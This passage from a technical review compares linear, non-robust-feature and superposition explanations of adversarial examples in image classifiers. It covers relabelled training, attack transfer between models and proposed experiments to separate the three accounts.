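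Adding classes made the narrow toy networks more vulnerable, but here the network with ten classes was more robust than the one with two. The two results are compatible because a standard ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions before its class scores, more than enough for ten classes. With that much room, finer labels may help a network keep features apart, while in a narrow layer the extra classes have to overlap.

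This also complicates the toy result that networks with one dimension per class have almost no adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues gave every class its own label as well as its own dimension, so training required the network to tell all the classes apart. Their result does not show that having enough dimensions would also protect a network whose labels group many features together. Frei and colleagues and Li and colleagues both analysed settings where it does not.

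## Are interference effects themselves non-robust features?

Interference effects can be non-robust features under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues. A readout from a crowded layer is a function of the input, so it counts as a feature. It can predict the label on ordinary inputs and still fail under a small attack, even if the property it represents is hard to alter. It is less clear whether such features can explain why relabelled training works.

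### A fragile readout of a robust property

Suppose that each input consists of 100 properties. The first, $a$, is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The other 99 have nothing to do with the label. Each is zero on 98% of inputs, and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. A network represents all 100 along random directions in 20 dimensions, so its readout for the first property is

$$r = a + \sum_{i=1}^{99} c_i b_i$$

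where $b_i$ are the other properties and $c_i$ the inner products of their directions with the first. These inner products are typically about 0.2 in size. An ordinary input activates about two of the other properties, so interference rarely changes the sign of the readout.

The table applies Goh's formula for linear features to a max-norm attack. Non-robustness is the usefulness that a feature loses per unit of budget.

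| Feature | Usefulness | Non-robustness | Usefulness under attack, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, $a$ | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| The readout, $r$ | 0.95 | 17.8 | −0.83 |
| The interference alone | 0 | 56 | −5.6 |

The property remains useful at any perturbation budget below 1, but the readout of it is useful only at budgets below about 0.05. The readout is therefore a useful non-robust feature, although the property it measures is robust. These data contain no fragile property that predicts the label, and a network with 100 dimensions could read $a$ without interference.

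The readout is formally a feature of this dataset even if no network computes it, because the definition covers every function of the input. Superposition is one reason a network might use the readout instead of $a$ itself.

Stevinson and colleagues contrast their account with the non-robust-feature account by arguing that the same feature can be robust or brittle, depending on whether its direction interferes with the directions that matter for the decision. Under the 2019 definitions, the two accounts don't conflict here, because the property and its readout are different functions and only the property is robust.

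### Goh's two constructions

Goh arrived at a similar mixture without a neural network, while looking for useful non-robust features in a linear task: telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The candidates were the singular vectors of the data, which are uncorrelated directions in pixel space. Under an L2 attack, a direction is more robust the more the images vary along it. Directions with fine detail turned out to be both less robust and less useful, and no single direction was clearly useful and non-robust. Goh therefore built such features by combining directions in two ways:

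- **Many weak directions.** Goh took all the directions below a threshold of robustness and added them up, choosing each sign to match the direction's correlation with the label. If 100 such directions each have a usefulness of 0.05 and the images vary equally along them, the sum has a usefulness of 0.5. Under an L2 attack, it is exactly as fragile as each direction alone.
- **A contaminated robust direction.** Goh mixed a robust, useful direction with a fragile one that had almost no correlation with the label. The mixture was both useful and fragile.

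Goh thought the sum of weak directions was closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. Goh also thought the contaminated direction exposed a flaw in their definition, because the direction's usefulness and fragility come from different parts of it.

The superposed readout has the same form as the contaminated direction. It combines a robust, useful property $a$ with interference that is useless and very fragile.

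Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures but wrote that their experiments rule them out. Engstrom and colleagues argued that fixed targets would pair the robust part with the wrong label.

This argument assumes the new network can separate the two parts. Suppose it can compute only the mixture. The attack has made the mixture positive on images with the new label "cat" and negative on those with the new label "dog". A network that learns this rule will also classify clean images correctly, because the mixture predicts their labels too.

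### Evidence and interference in one attack

The earlier example with four classes in two dimensions, where classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4, shows when the argument holds. If inputs may fall below zero, the best L2 attack from class 1 to class 2 is

$$\delta = s\,(-1,\, 1,\, 1,\, -1) = s\,(-1,\, 1,\, 0,\, 0) + s\,(0,\, 0,\, 1,\, -1)$$

The changes to inputs 1 and 2 are evidence about the class, since they make the input less like class 1 and more like class 2. The changes to inputs 3 and 4 are irrelevant to which of those two classes is larger, and affect the network's answer only through interference. Each pair of changes accounts for half of the attack's squared length and half of the change in the gap between the two scores.

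Evidence makes up a smaller share in more crowded networks. For $k$ classes with random directions in $m$ dimensions, its share of the squared length of the best L2 attack is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + (k-2)/m}$$

With 100 classes in 20 dimensions, evidence accounts for 17% of the effect on the gap. A max-norm attack changes every input by the same amount, including inputs that interfere only weakly, and evidence's share is then only about 7%.

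### What could a new network learn from it?

When the targets are random, the original content is the same, on average, for every label. Attacks on class 1 and class 3 that aim at class 2 both raise input 2 and lower input 4, while their changes to inputs 1 and 3 cancel on average. This is enough for a new network to learn that a high input 2 means class 2, even if it has a separate dimension for every class and no interference. Goh measured this leakage of robust features on CIFAR-10.

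With fixed targets, the evidence points the wrong way. Suppose that every input gets the label of the next class and that $s$ is 0.3, which is enough to fool the first network:

| Clean input | Attacked input | New label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3) | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.3, −0.3, 0.7, 0.3) | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.7) | 1 |

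The largest input still belongs to the original class, as it must in an adversarial example. A linear classifier with a separate dimension for each input, trained by gradient descent from zero weights, learns to misclassify each of the four clean inputs as the next class. Engstrom and colleagues would predict this result.

The result changes if the new network keeps the first network's encoder and learns only a new decoder. The encoder maps the attacked inputs with the new label 1 to the activation (0.6, −0.4), and those with the new label 2 to (0.4, 0.6). A clean input of class 1 maps to (1, 0), which is 34 degrees from the first activation and 56 degrees from the second. The new network correctly gives it label 1, and by symmetry it gets the other three right. This works for any attack strong enough to fool the first network.

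A two-dimensional network could also fit the relabelled inputs with the labels in a different order around the circle. If the labels are evenly spaced, it misclassifies all four clean inputs. Interference can therefore explain success with fixed targets only if the new network has nearly the same interference pattern as the old one. The experiment from Ilyas and colleagues rules out only mixtures that are peculiar to one network.

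This condition is demanding because the superposition account has to explain why separately trained networks would arrange their features in similar ways. The new networks in that experiment started from fresh random weights and still classified well over a third of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five different designs on perturbations made for a single ResNet-50, and these networks learned from the perturbations to varying degrees.

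Both accounts can explain the results of the control in which Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations for an adversarially trained network. With fixed targets, the new network did worse than guessing on clean CIFAR-10 images, but with random targets it reached 25.2% accuracy. In the four-class example, we would expect these results from a network without interference, whose attacks contain only evidence. We would also expect them if robust training stops a network from relying on fragile patterns in the images.

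### Could interference itself be informative?

So far, the interfering inputs have been unrelated to the label, but real properties often occur together. If input 3 tended to be active in pictures of class 2, a positive weight on it would improve the network's guesses about class 2. Stevinson and colleagues regard it as an open question whether networks only suppress interference or also use it constructively.

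Constructive interference would make the fixed-target result much easier to explain. A perturbation that raised input 3 would contain real information about class 2, and a new network could learn from it however that network arranged its own features. But then the data would contain a pattern that predicts the label and that an attacker can alter, which is the non-robust-feature account. Superposition would explain only how the network represents the pattern, since the pattern's predictive value would come from the data.

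Gorton and Lewis explain relabelled training in one line, saying that attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". A circuit is a group of connected units that computes something. Gorton and Lewis did not test this explanation, and the four-class example suggests that it is incomplete. The attack from class 1 to class 2 raises input 3 and so activates whatever detects class 3. That detector is useful for recognising class 3, but the new label is 2. A network that reads input 3 separately would wrongly learn to associate it with class 2.

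The explanation also requires either that the new network combines its circuits in much the same way as the old one, or that the circuits the attack activates also help to recognise the target class. The second condition would mean that the perturbation contains useful non-robust features.

### Entangled features in photographs

The mixtures described so far come from constructed data. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) looked for a connection between robust and non-robust features in networks trained on photographs. They suspected that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to unrelated quirks of the dataset.

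They trained networks on relabelled images in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features were useful. They then tested these networks on images meant to contain only robust useful features. They made the test images with the same activation-matching procedure as the robustified set, using filter networks they had adversarially trained at L2 budgets from 1/16 to 1. If the two kinds of feature were independent, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

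| Training set | CIFAR-10, clean images | CIFAR-10, robust features only | ImageNet-9, clean images | ImageNet-9, robust features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

ImageNet-9 has nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, here in images of 64 by 64 pixels. The ranges cover the different filter networks.

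The fixed-target rows are the better evidence, because leaked robust features should push accuracy below chance. On ImageNet-9, the networks' accuracy was about twice chance. On CIFAR-10, it was only one to four percentage points above chance, and accuracy on clean images was about half what Ilyas and colleagues had reported. Springer and colleagues concluded that at least some non-robust features respond to the same patterns as robust ones.

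Imperfect filtering could explain part of this result. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on a robustified dataset was still vulnerable, mainly through weaknesses it shared with other networks. Some non-robust features may therefore survive the filtering, in which case the test images would have contained them too.

Superposition could also produce the result. In the four-class example, the network that kept the old encoder was trained only on attacked inputs with fixed wrong labels, yet it correctly classified clean inputs, which contain only robust properties. It succeeded because the same readout responds to the evidence and to the interference. Springer and colleagues attribute the connection to the photographs, where a nose is part of a dog. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from superposition, which attributes the connection to the network's weights.

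### Bug or feature?

Much of the debate is about whether adversarial examples are "bugs", meaning faults of the model, or "features", meaning patterns that help the model classify clean images. This matters in practice because repairing a model's faults would remove only the adversarial examples that are bugs.

Stephen Casper reviewed the evidence in 2023 and said that adversarial examples are "definitively" features. Casper's more detailed conclusion was milder, placing them probably somewhere between bugs and features, but mostly features. Relabelled training was the strongest evidence for this view. Nakkiran's attacks showed that bugs exist, but Casper thought it mattered that finding them took a specially designed attack.

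Casper counted the evidence on superposition as moderate support for the feature view, mainly because of a 2022 study in which deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. If narrow layers contain more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, the deep, narrow networks should have been less robust.

A commenter was surprised by this verdict, arguing that superposition could plausibly explain why adversarial examples might be bugs and still be very common, even in larger models. The commenter also saw no reason to expect more superposition in a deep, narrow network than in a shallow, wide one with the same features and number of neurons. Casper replied that a thin layer has to hold more information per neuron than a wide one to represent the same amount of information about an input.

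Casper's reply is right about a single layer, and interference does arise within layers. But a deep network doesn't have to represent every feature in every layer. It can discard some features early and compute others late, so its narrow layers may not represent more features per dimension. The robustness of deep, narrow networks is therefore weak evidence against superposition unless someone also measures how many features each layer represents.

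Stevinson and colleagues see interference as a complement to explanations based on the data, and they take neither side. Their position fits the cat-and-dog example, where the answer depends on which part of the readout we consider. The readout as a whole is a feature in the 2019 sense because it predicts the label, but the interference in it is closer to a bug, since it predicts nothing and makes the readout fragile.

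Removing interference from the readout would make it slightly more accurate on clean inputs. But a layer of fixed width can remove all interference only by representing fewer features, which may lower accuracy elsewhere. A wider layer could avoid that loss of accuracy, but it would not remove a fragile pattern that really predicts the label.

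## Why do attacks transfer between models?

All three explanations attribute transfer to something the attacked model and the second model share. The linear explanation is that both models have nearly the same linear classifier. The non-robust-feature explanation is that they rely on the same fragile patterns, and the superposition explanation is that their features interfere in the same way.

### How often attacks transfer

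Attacks transfer less reliably than is often assumed. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used PGD to attack an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-style photographs, then tested the attacked images on three ordinary networks with other architectures. At a max-norm budget of 4/255, the attack fooled the ResNet-50 every time but the other networks only 2.8% of the time on average. At 16/255, that average rose to 6.2%. When the attack aimed at a particular class, none of the other networks chose that class at either budget.

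Attack methods designed to transfer do better. The best one that Wang and colleagues tested fooled the other networks 14.3% of the time at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 71.9% at 16/255. They warn that results at 16/255 may overstate transfer, because a perturbation that large can damage the image itself and lower the accuracy even of models that share no weakness.

Transfer is much stronger between closely related networks. Nakkiran's ordinary PGD attacks, with a perturbation size of 8/255, fooled a new CIFAR-10 network of the same design about half the time. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between smaller and larger versions of the same design, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201.

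A shared design is not enough for attacks to transfer, though. With perturbations limited to 4/255, attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. Among four adversarially trained networks of different designs, attacks transferred 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks on these networks succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time, so transferred attacks were about 18% as successful as direct ones. For ordinary networks, which direct attacks almost always fool, the ratio was roughly 3%.

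### A shared linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that ordinary networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. Learning algorithms generalise, so different samples of the data should lead to similar weights, and a perturbation that matches one model's weights should roughly match another's. A rough match is enough if the perturbation is large enough and points at least partly in a direction that increases the second model's loss.

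"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether different models make the same mistakes by attacking a maxout network on MNIST and giving the resulting images to two other models. When the maxout network and the other model both erred, softmax regression, which is linear, chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial-basis network, which is far from linear, did so 54.3% of the time. Two models that chose among the nine wrong digits at random would agree about 11% of the time. Over all the maxout network's errors, including those where the other model was right, softmax regression chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the radial-basis network 16.0%.

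The gap between the two models fits the linear explanation, but some agreement would occur even if that explanation were wrong. A damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, so any two reasonable classifiers will tend to confuse the same digits, especially at a budget of 0.25, where people can see the perturbation. This may partly explain why even the radial-basis network agreed so often. Goodfellow and colleagues said that their hypothesis did not explain all the shared mistakes.

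The explanation that different networks resemble one linear classifier also works less well for photographs. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) reports that Liu and colleagues showed in 2017 that it does not hold for models trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues' targeted attacks also suggest this, since networks that resembled one linear classifier should often make the same mistake. But the test is much harder with 1,000 classes than with ten, because the attack fails even if the network answers with a breed of dog similar to the target.

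### Shared fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the data. If photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, models trained on separate samples of photographs are likely to learn many of the same patterns. An attack that reverses one of these patterns will affect every model that relies on it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports results for five network designs trained on images from fixed-target attacks against a ResNet-50. Some designs learned more from these images than others, as judged by accuracy on clean images. After ordinary training, those same designs were also easier to fool with attacks transferred from the ResNet-50. This would be expected if some designs are better than others at picking up the fragile patterns that a ResNet-50 uses.

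The trend comes from only five designs, which differ in many ways besides the patterns they learn. The superposition account also predicts it. In the earlier four-class example, a two-dimensional network that arranged its features as the attacked network did could learn the correct rule from fixed-target attacks, and attacks would also transfer to it. The trend is therefore good evidence that transfer and the success of relabelled training have a common cause, but it does not identify that cause.

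The account plausibly explains the results for robust networks. Adversarial training stops networks from using many fragile patterns, so robust networks have fewer patterns to choose from and should overlap more in those they use. Wang and colleagues mapped the pixels each network was most sensitive to. The maps of ordinary networks were noisy and agreed weakly, while those of robust networks concentrated on meaningful parts of the image. Attacks on a robust network also transferred well to ordinary ones when large perturbations were allowed. With a limit of 16/255, PGD attacks on a robust Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average.

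### A shared interference pattern

Two networks that start from different random weights will rarely represent "cat" along the same direction in activation space. Stevinson and colleagues proved that this need not prevent transfer. Take their linear toy network, with encoder $W_e$ and class directions $w_c$, and make a second network by rotating or reflecting every direction with the same matrix $Q$, where $Q^\top Q = I$. The best attack from class $s$ to class $t$ on the second network follows

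$$(QW_e)^\top (Qw_t - Qw_s) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_t - w_s) = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

This is the best attack on the first network. The rotation changes all the feature directions but not the inner products between them, and the attack depends only on those.

The class scores don't change either, because $(Qw_c) \cdot (QW_e x) = w_c \cdot W_e x$. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, as Elhage and colleagues had pointed out for their own toy networks. Every attack on one network then works on the other, with or without superposition. The proof shows that the orientation of the features doesn't matter, but it doesn't cover networks whose interference patterns differ.

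In the original network of the four-class example, class 3 points away from class 1, so the third value of the attacked input (0.46, 0.44, 0.04, 0) lowers the readout for class 1 to 0.42, below the 0.44 for class 2. A second network could have classes 3 and 4 swapped, so that class 3 points away from class 2. The same third value would then lower the readout for class 2 to 0.40 and leave the readout for class 1 at 0.46, so the second network would classify the input correctly, by a wider margin than it would without interference. Both networks are equally accurate on clean inputs, and no rotation turns one into the other.

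If nothing in the data favours one arrangement, separately trained networks will seldom agree. Seven classes can stand in 360 different orders around a circle, even if rotations and reflections don't count as different. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that correlations between inputs narrow the choice, and tested this with three kinds of training data:

- **Uncorrelated:** each input is active or inactive independently of the others.
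- **Paired:** the inputs of two classes are coupled, so that when one is active, so is the other.
- **Global:** the classes form a ring, and each example has a random phase $\phi$. The probability that class $c$ of $k$ is active is $p_{\text{base}} + A\cos(\phi + 2\pi c/k)$, so neighbours on the ring tend to be active together.

They trained ten networks on each kind of data and compared all 45 pairs. To measure the geometric similarity of two networks, they listed the cosine similarity of every two class directions in each network, then computed the correlation between the two lists.

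| Input correlations | Attacks that transfer | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 30 in 10 | Similarity, 90 in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Paired | 33% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global | 98% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The independent replication of the toy study found the same trend in similarity and transfer, including in larger networks. Its paired and global correlations differed from the original values, which the replicators attributed to different parameter settings.

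### How correlations arrange features

Stevinson and colleagues think that networks keep features apart if they are often active together, since these have the most opportunity to interfere. This seems true only when there is enough room. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks usually made correlated features orthogonal when they could. With less room, the networks placed them side by side, and with even less, they merged them into one direction. Features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions. In the replication, coupled classes also stayed nearly orthogonal in wider layers and pointed in more similar directions in narrow ones.

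Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain why it can help for feature directions to point partly the same way. If two features usually occur together, activating one is evidence for the other, so the interference between them strengthens a correct reading. They trained reconstruction networks on 12 features with ring-shaped correlations. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle that matched the data. Those with six to ten dimensions used antipodal pairs, and those with 12 made the features orthogonal.

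Prieto and colleagues also found circles with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia, then trained a network to compress these records into 1,000 dimensions. The directions for the months formed a ring in calendar order, and "Christmas" lay near December. Correlations in natural data can therefore determine how a network arranges its features, but so can the width of the layer. Two networks of different widths might develop different interference patterns even if they learned from the same data.

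### Same data, different weaknesses

The uncorrelated case best distinguishes between the explanations. The networks learned the same task from the same kind of data and classified clean inputs well, but 95% of attacks failed to transfer.

The linear explanation predicts that attacks should transfer between these networks, because the networks are exactly linear and learning the same task should give them similar weights. The attacks did not transfer because the weights differ. The narrow layer rules out the ideal solution, in which each input affects only its own class, and leaves many compromises that work about equally well. Goodfellow and colleagues could reply that only the part of a network that resembles the common linear classifier should produce transferable attacks. But they would then need more than the linear explanation to determine how large that part is.

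In these networks, having similar interference patterns is almost the same as having similar linear classifiers. The encoder and decoder directions for each class nearly coincide, so the table of inner products between them is also the matrix that turns inputs into scores. Superposition helps explain why two networks trained on the same data may or may not have similar matrices.

The non-robust-feature account does not directly predict the failures to transfer, because every network learned the same predictive inputs, but it can accommodate them more easily than the linear explanation can. Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer when they exploit useful features, and accept that other attacks exist. When inputs are uncorrelated, the interference that makes an attack succeed carries no information about which of the two classes is larger. They would call such an attack a bug and expect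 it not to transfer, just as Nakkiran's specially designed attacks did not.

The 98% figure is harder to interpret because correlating the inputs changes more than the geometry. If the inputs for classes 2 and 3 are often active together, a high input 3 is real evidence for class 2, so the interference between them is informative. When an attack that raises input 3 transfers, it is true both that the networks share an interference pattern and that they have learned the same predictive pattern. The rise from 5% to 98% therefore supports superposition less clearly than the initial 5% does.

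### Attacks on inputs and on representations

An attack can also change a network's activations directly instead of its input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on inputs can transfer between networks, while attacks on activations usually don't unless the two networks' representations are aligned.

Their proof uses a network that computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector and $w$ the output weights. A second network has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks compute the same function and every input attack transfers perfectly. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to the activations, the output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ in the first network and by $w \cdot Q\delta$ in the second. For a random rotation, the effect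 of the best attack is as likely to be reversed as not. Its typical size, as a share of the original effect, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where $H$ is the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, as in the last layer of a ResNet-18, this is 3.5%.

The matrix $Q$ need not be a rotation. For example, doubling one activation coordinate and halving the output weights applied to it changes the angles between the class directions but leaves every output the same. For the superposition account, this means that two networks can share all their attacks and still score low on the geometric similarity that Stevinson and colleagues measured. The networks have to match in how strongly each input affects each score, which depends on the encoder and decoder together.

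Gupta and colleagues tested their claim on ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed. They looked for a single perturbation that would make networks assign all 20 CIFAR-10 images of one class to another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks the attacker had not used. Activation perturbations worked much less well on those networks, though perturbations in an early layer sometimes transferred. The perturbation budgets ran from 0.25 to 1.0, well above the usual 8/255, so some of the transferable attacks may have visibly changed the images.

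Activation attacks did transfer between 13 versions of one language model that differed only in their fine-tuning. The cosine similarity of their activations on the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for separately developed models. These results show that networks can be vulnerable to the same input attacks without their activations pointing in the same directions. All three explanations allow for this, so the difference in transfer between input attacks and activation attacks does not favour superposition.

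Similarity inside the networks might still predict transfer. Klause and Bunzel tested this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among a set of images in one network's activations with those in another's. Rotating the activations does not change the score. Across many convolutional networks, CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. A decision tree predicted transfer with more than 90% accuracy for black-box attacks, which use only a model's outputs, and for one optimisation-based attack. It did not reach that accuracy for the other attacks, and its results varied between subsets of the data. CKA may be too coarse, because it mainly reflects the largest differences between activations on clean images, while an attack can exploit small ones.

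### From toy networks to photographs

Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in toy networks, but they also checked whether image classifiers develop consistent interference patterns. For vision transformers with narrow layers, they computed each model's table of similarities between class directions and compared the tables across random seeds. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10, 0.89 to 0.92 on CIFAR-100 and 0.90 to 0.99 on Tiny-ImageNet. If these patterns determine transfer as they do in the toy networks, attacks should transfer well between models trained from different seeds.

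The transfer that Nakkiran found between CIFAR-10 networks of the same design is broadly consistent with this explanation, but also with the others. Agreement in the last layer also does not guarantee transfer, because an attack on pixels has to pass through all the earlier layers, and two networks could arrange their classes in the same way while responding to different details of the image. Nakkiran's non-transferable attacks succeeded on almost every image, so networks of the same design must have many unshared weaknesses as well as shared ones. A supporter of superposition could attribute the shared weaknesses to correlated features and the unshared ones to features whose arrangement the data do not determine. Nobody has yet tested this division in an image classifier.

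The weak transfer between ImageNet models of different designs is a more serious problem. Photographs are full of correlated features, and if correlations fixed the interference pattern regardless of the network, plain PGD should succeed far more than 2.8% of the time. Perhaps different designs represent different features, or arrange the same ones differently, as networks of different widths did in the experiments by Prieto and colleagues. The non-robust-feature account needs a similar qualification, that different designs rely on largely different fragile patterns. Neither account predicted how much the design would matter.

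Models may also share more than one kind of weakness. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared classifiers that distinguish real pictures from faked ones. For one attack method, transfer depended more on whether the two detectors had the same underlying network, and for another, more on whether they had the same pretraining and training data. The study did not measure gradients or representations, but its results suggest that which similarities between models matter for transfer depends partly on the attack.

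## Which experiments could tell the explanations apart?

The three explanations often predict the same result, because most experiments change several things at once. Their predictions differ more clearly when an experiment changes only one thing. In this table, "more vulnerable" means that a smaller perturbation can fool the network.

| What increases | Linear explanation | Non-robust-feature explanation | Superposition explanation |
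|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions, with no new information | Vulnerability rises if the weights don't shrink enough to compensate | No change | No change |
| Superposition pressure, with the same task | Depends on whether the gradients grow | No change, since the data are the same | Vulnerability rises, unless the interference pattern is harmless |
| Brittle patterns that predict the label | Depends on whether the gradients grow | Vulnerability rises | No change, unless the patterns crowd the layer |
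| Amount of training data | No change | No change, or a rise as the network finds more brittle patterns | No change |

The linear explanation makes no firm prediction in the middle rows because it takes a network's weights as given. The bottom row separates all three explanations from overfitting, but hardly separates them from one another. The bottom-row experiment also needs a control for wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when networks fitted labels that had been flipped on purpose, their test error rose, and their error under attack rose even more. If 5% of labels are wrong, a training set ten times as large has ten times as many wrong labels to memorise, so more data could make a network more vulnerable for that reason alone.

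### Two facts that fit every explanation

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy and makes networks easier to interpret. Neither fact favours one explanation, because all three can account for both.

For the linear explanation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that training on an equal mix of clean images and small fast-gradient-sign attacks is roughly equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty of ε/2 times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries. This penalty tends to push small entries to zero, so the gradient should look less noisy. It also makes the network less sensitive to changes in the input, which can reduce accuracy when classes differ only slightly.

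According to the non-robust-feature explanation, a network trained to be robust loses accuracy because it gives up patterns that predict the label, and it becomes easier to interpret because people can see more of the patterns that remain. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition gives a network extra capacity, so reducing it lowers accuracy. Less superposition would also make the network easier to interpret, because each unit could represent a single concept with less noise.

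Measuring how the accuracy lost to adversarial training changes with network width might separate these accounts. The loss should shrink in wider networks if it comes from lost capacity. Width should matter less if the loss comes from discarded patterns, although a wider network may also learn robust patterns better. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features. They point out that it should always reduce the number if robust networks are easier to interpret only because they have fewer features.

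### What adversarial training can and cannot show

Adversarial training flattens a network's gradients, discourages it from using brittle patterns and changes how many features it represents. Comparing networks before and after training therefore can't show which change made them robust. In Elimadi's toy network, for example, adversarial training removed all 70 weak features, which reduced the number of brittle features and the crowding among features. The removed features had also interfered more with the others, on average, than those that remained.

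Gorton and Lewis argue that their hypothesis deserves credit for the surprising prediction that autoencoders would reconstruct robust networks more accurately, even if someone later finds another explanation. This is reasonable, but the hypothesis deserves less credit if a rival explanation would have predicted the same result. The non-robust-feature explanation implies that robust networks discard patterns, and a network with fewer patterns to represent should be easier to reconstruct.

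Adversarial training is more useful for refuting claims. If a network becomes robust while its number of features rises, then robustness does not require fewer features. Bereska and colleagues found such cases. On some three-class tasks, moderate adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it below its starting value, so the direction of the effect can depend on the attack budget.

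It also provides little evidence about the interference pattern. The robust toy networks that Gorton and Lewis trained had less superposition than the ordinary ones but a strikingly similar arrangement of features. Researchers would have to change the arrangement directly to test whether it matters.

### A task that varies dimension, crowding and brittle patterns separately

In their toy experiments, Stevinson and colleagues raised the superposition pressure, k/m, by adding classes. This also changes the task, because it gives the network more wrong answers to choose from. A better test would keep the number of classes fixed and make the layer narrower.

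Suppose there are 20 classes with evenly spread directions, and inputs can decrease as well as increase. Narrowing the layer from 20 dimensions to 5 should then roughly halve the L2 perturbation that an attacker needs for a typical pair of classes, without affecting the perturbation needed to change the true class. A narrower layer may also lower clean accuracy, so researchers should compare only inputs that every network classifies correctly, and measure the smallest successful perturbation instead of accuracy at a single perturbation size.

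The same task can include brittle patterns. Each class would get a few extra inputs that average 0.02 when that class is correct and 0 otherwise, so an attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.05 could easily reverse them. The main inputs need some noise, or the brittle ones would not help the network classify. An attack would count only if it left the ranking of the main inputs unchanged. As a control, researchers would shuffle the brittle values between examples, which breaks their link with the label but keeps the number and sizes of the inputs the same.

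To vary the number of dimensions, researchers would copy every input several times and leave the narrow layer alone. They would then train networks with every combination of these settings. Different results would count against each explanation:

- **Linear:** adding copies makes no difference, even when training starts from ordinary random weights.
- **Non-robust features:** shuffled brittle inputs do as much harm as predictive ones.
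- **Superposition:** narrowing the layer makes no difference, or networks with the same k/m are equally vulnerable however they arrange their features.

Each factor can probably create some vulnerability on its own, for simple mathematical reasons, so testing combinations would be more informative. A network with a narrow layer might drop the brittle patterns first, because they are the weakest. Narrowing the layer would then both increase interference and remove brittle patterns, and the two effects could cancel. This might partly explain why robust accuracy barely changed with layer width in the CIFAR-10 transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained.

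As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have varied all three factors. Stevinson and colleagues varied the numbers of classes and dimensions but included no brittle patterns. Elimadi chose in advance which features were robust, but the network's task was to reconstruct its inputs, and none of the features predicted a label. "Non-robust" meant only that a feature was small, which Elimadi describes as an approximation of the original definition.

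### Relabelled training with interference alone

Ordinary adversarial perturbations contain both evidence about the target class and interference between features. Training a new network on perturbed images relabelled as the target class therefore can't show which of the two the network learned from. In a toy model, researchers could remove the evidence and test whether a new network still learns from the interference alone.

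In the earlier example of 100 properties in 20 dimensions, one property is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the other 99 are unrelated to the label. The attacker leaves the cat-or-dog property alone and changes each of the others by 0.1, choosing the sign whose interference pushes the readout towards the wrong class. Together these changes move the readout by about 1.8. For a cat with no other active properties, the readout falls from 1 to about −0.8, so the network classifies it as a dog.

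The researchers then label the attacked cats "dog" and the attacked dogs "cat", and train new linear classifiers on top of three different layers. The table gives each classifier's score, up to a common factor, for a clean cat after one step of gradient descent from zero weights. A positive score means "cat".

| Layer of the new network | Score for a clean cat | Expected result on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
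| 100 dimensions, no superposition | −1 | Wrong |
| 20 dimensions, same feature directions as the attacked network | About 0.8 | Mostly right |
| 20 dimensions, unrelated directions | −1, give or take about 0.2 | Wrong |

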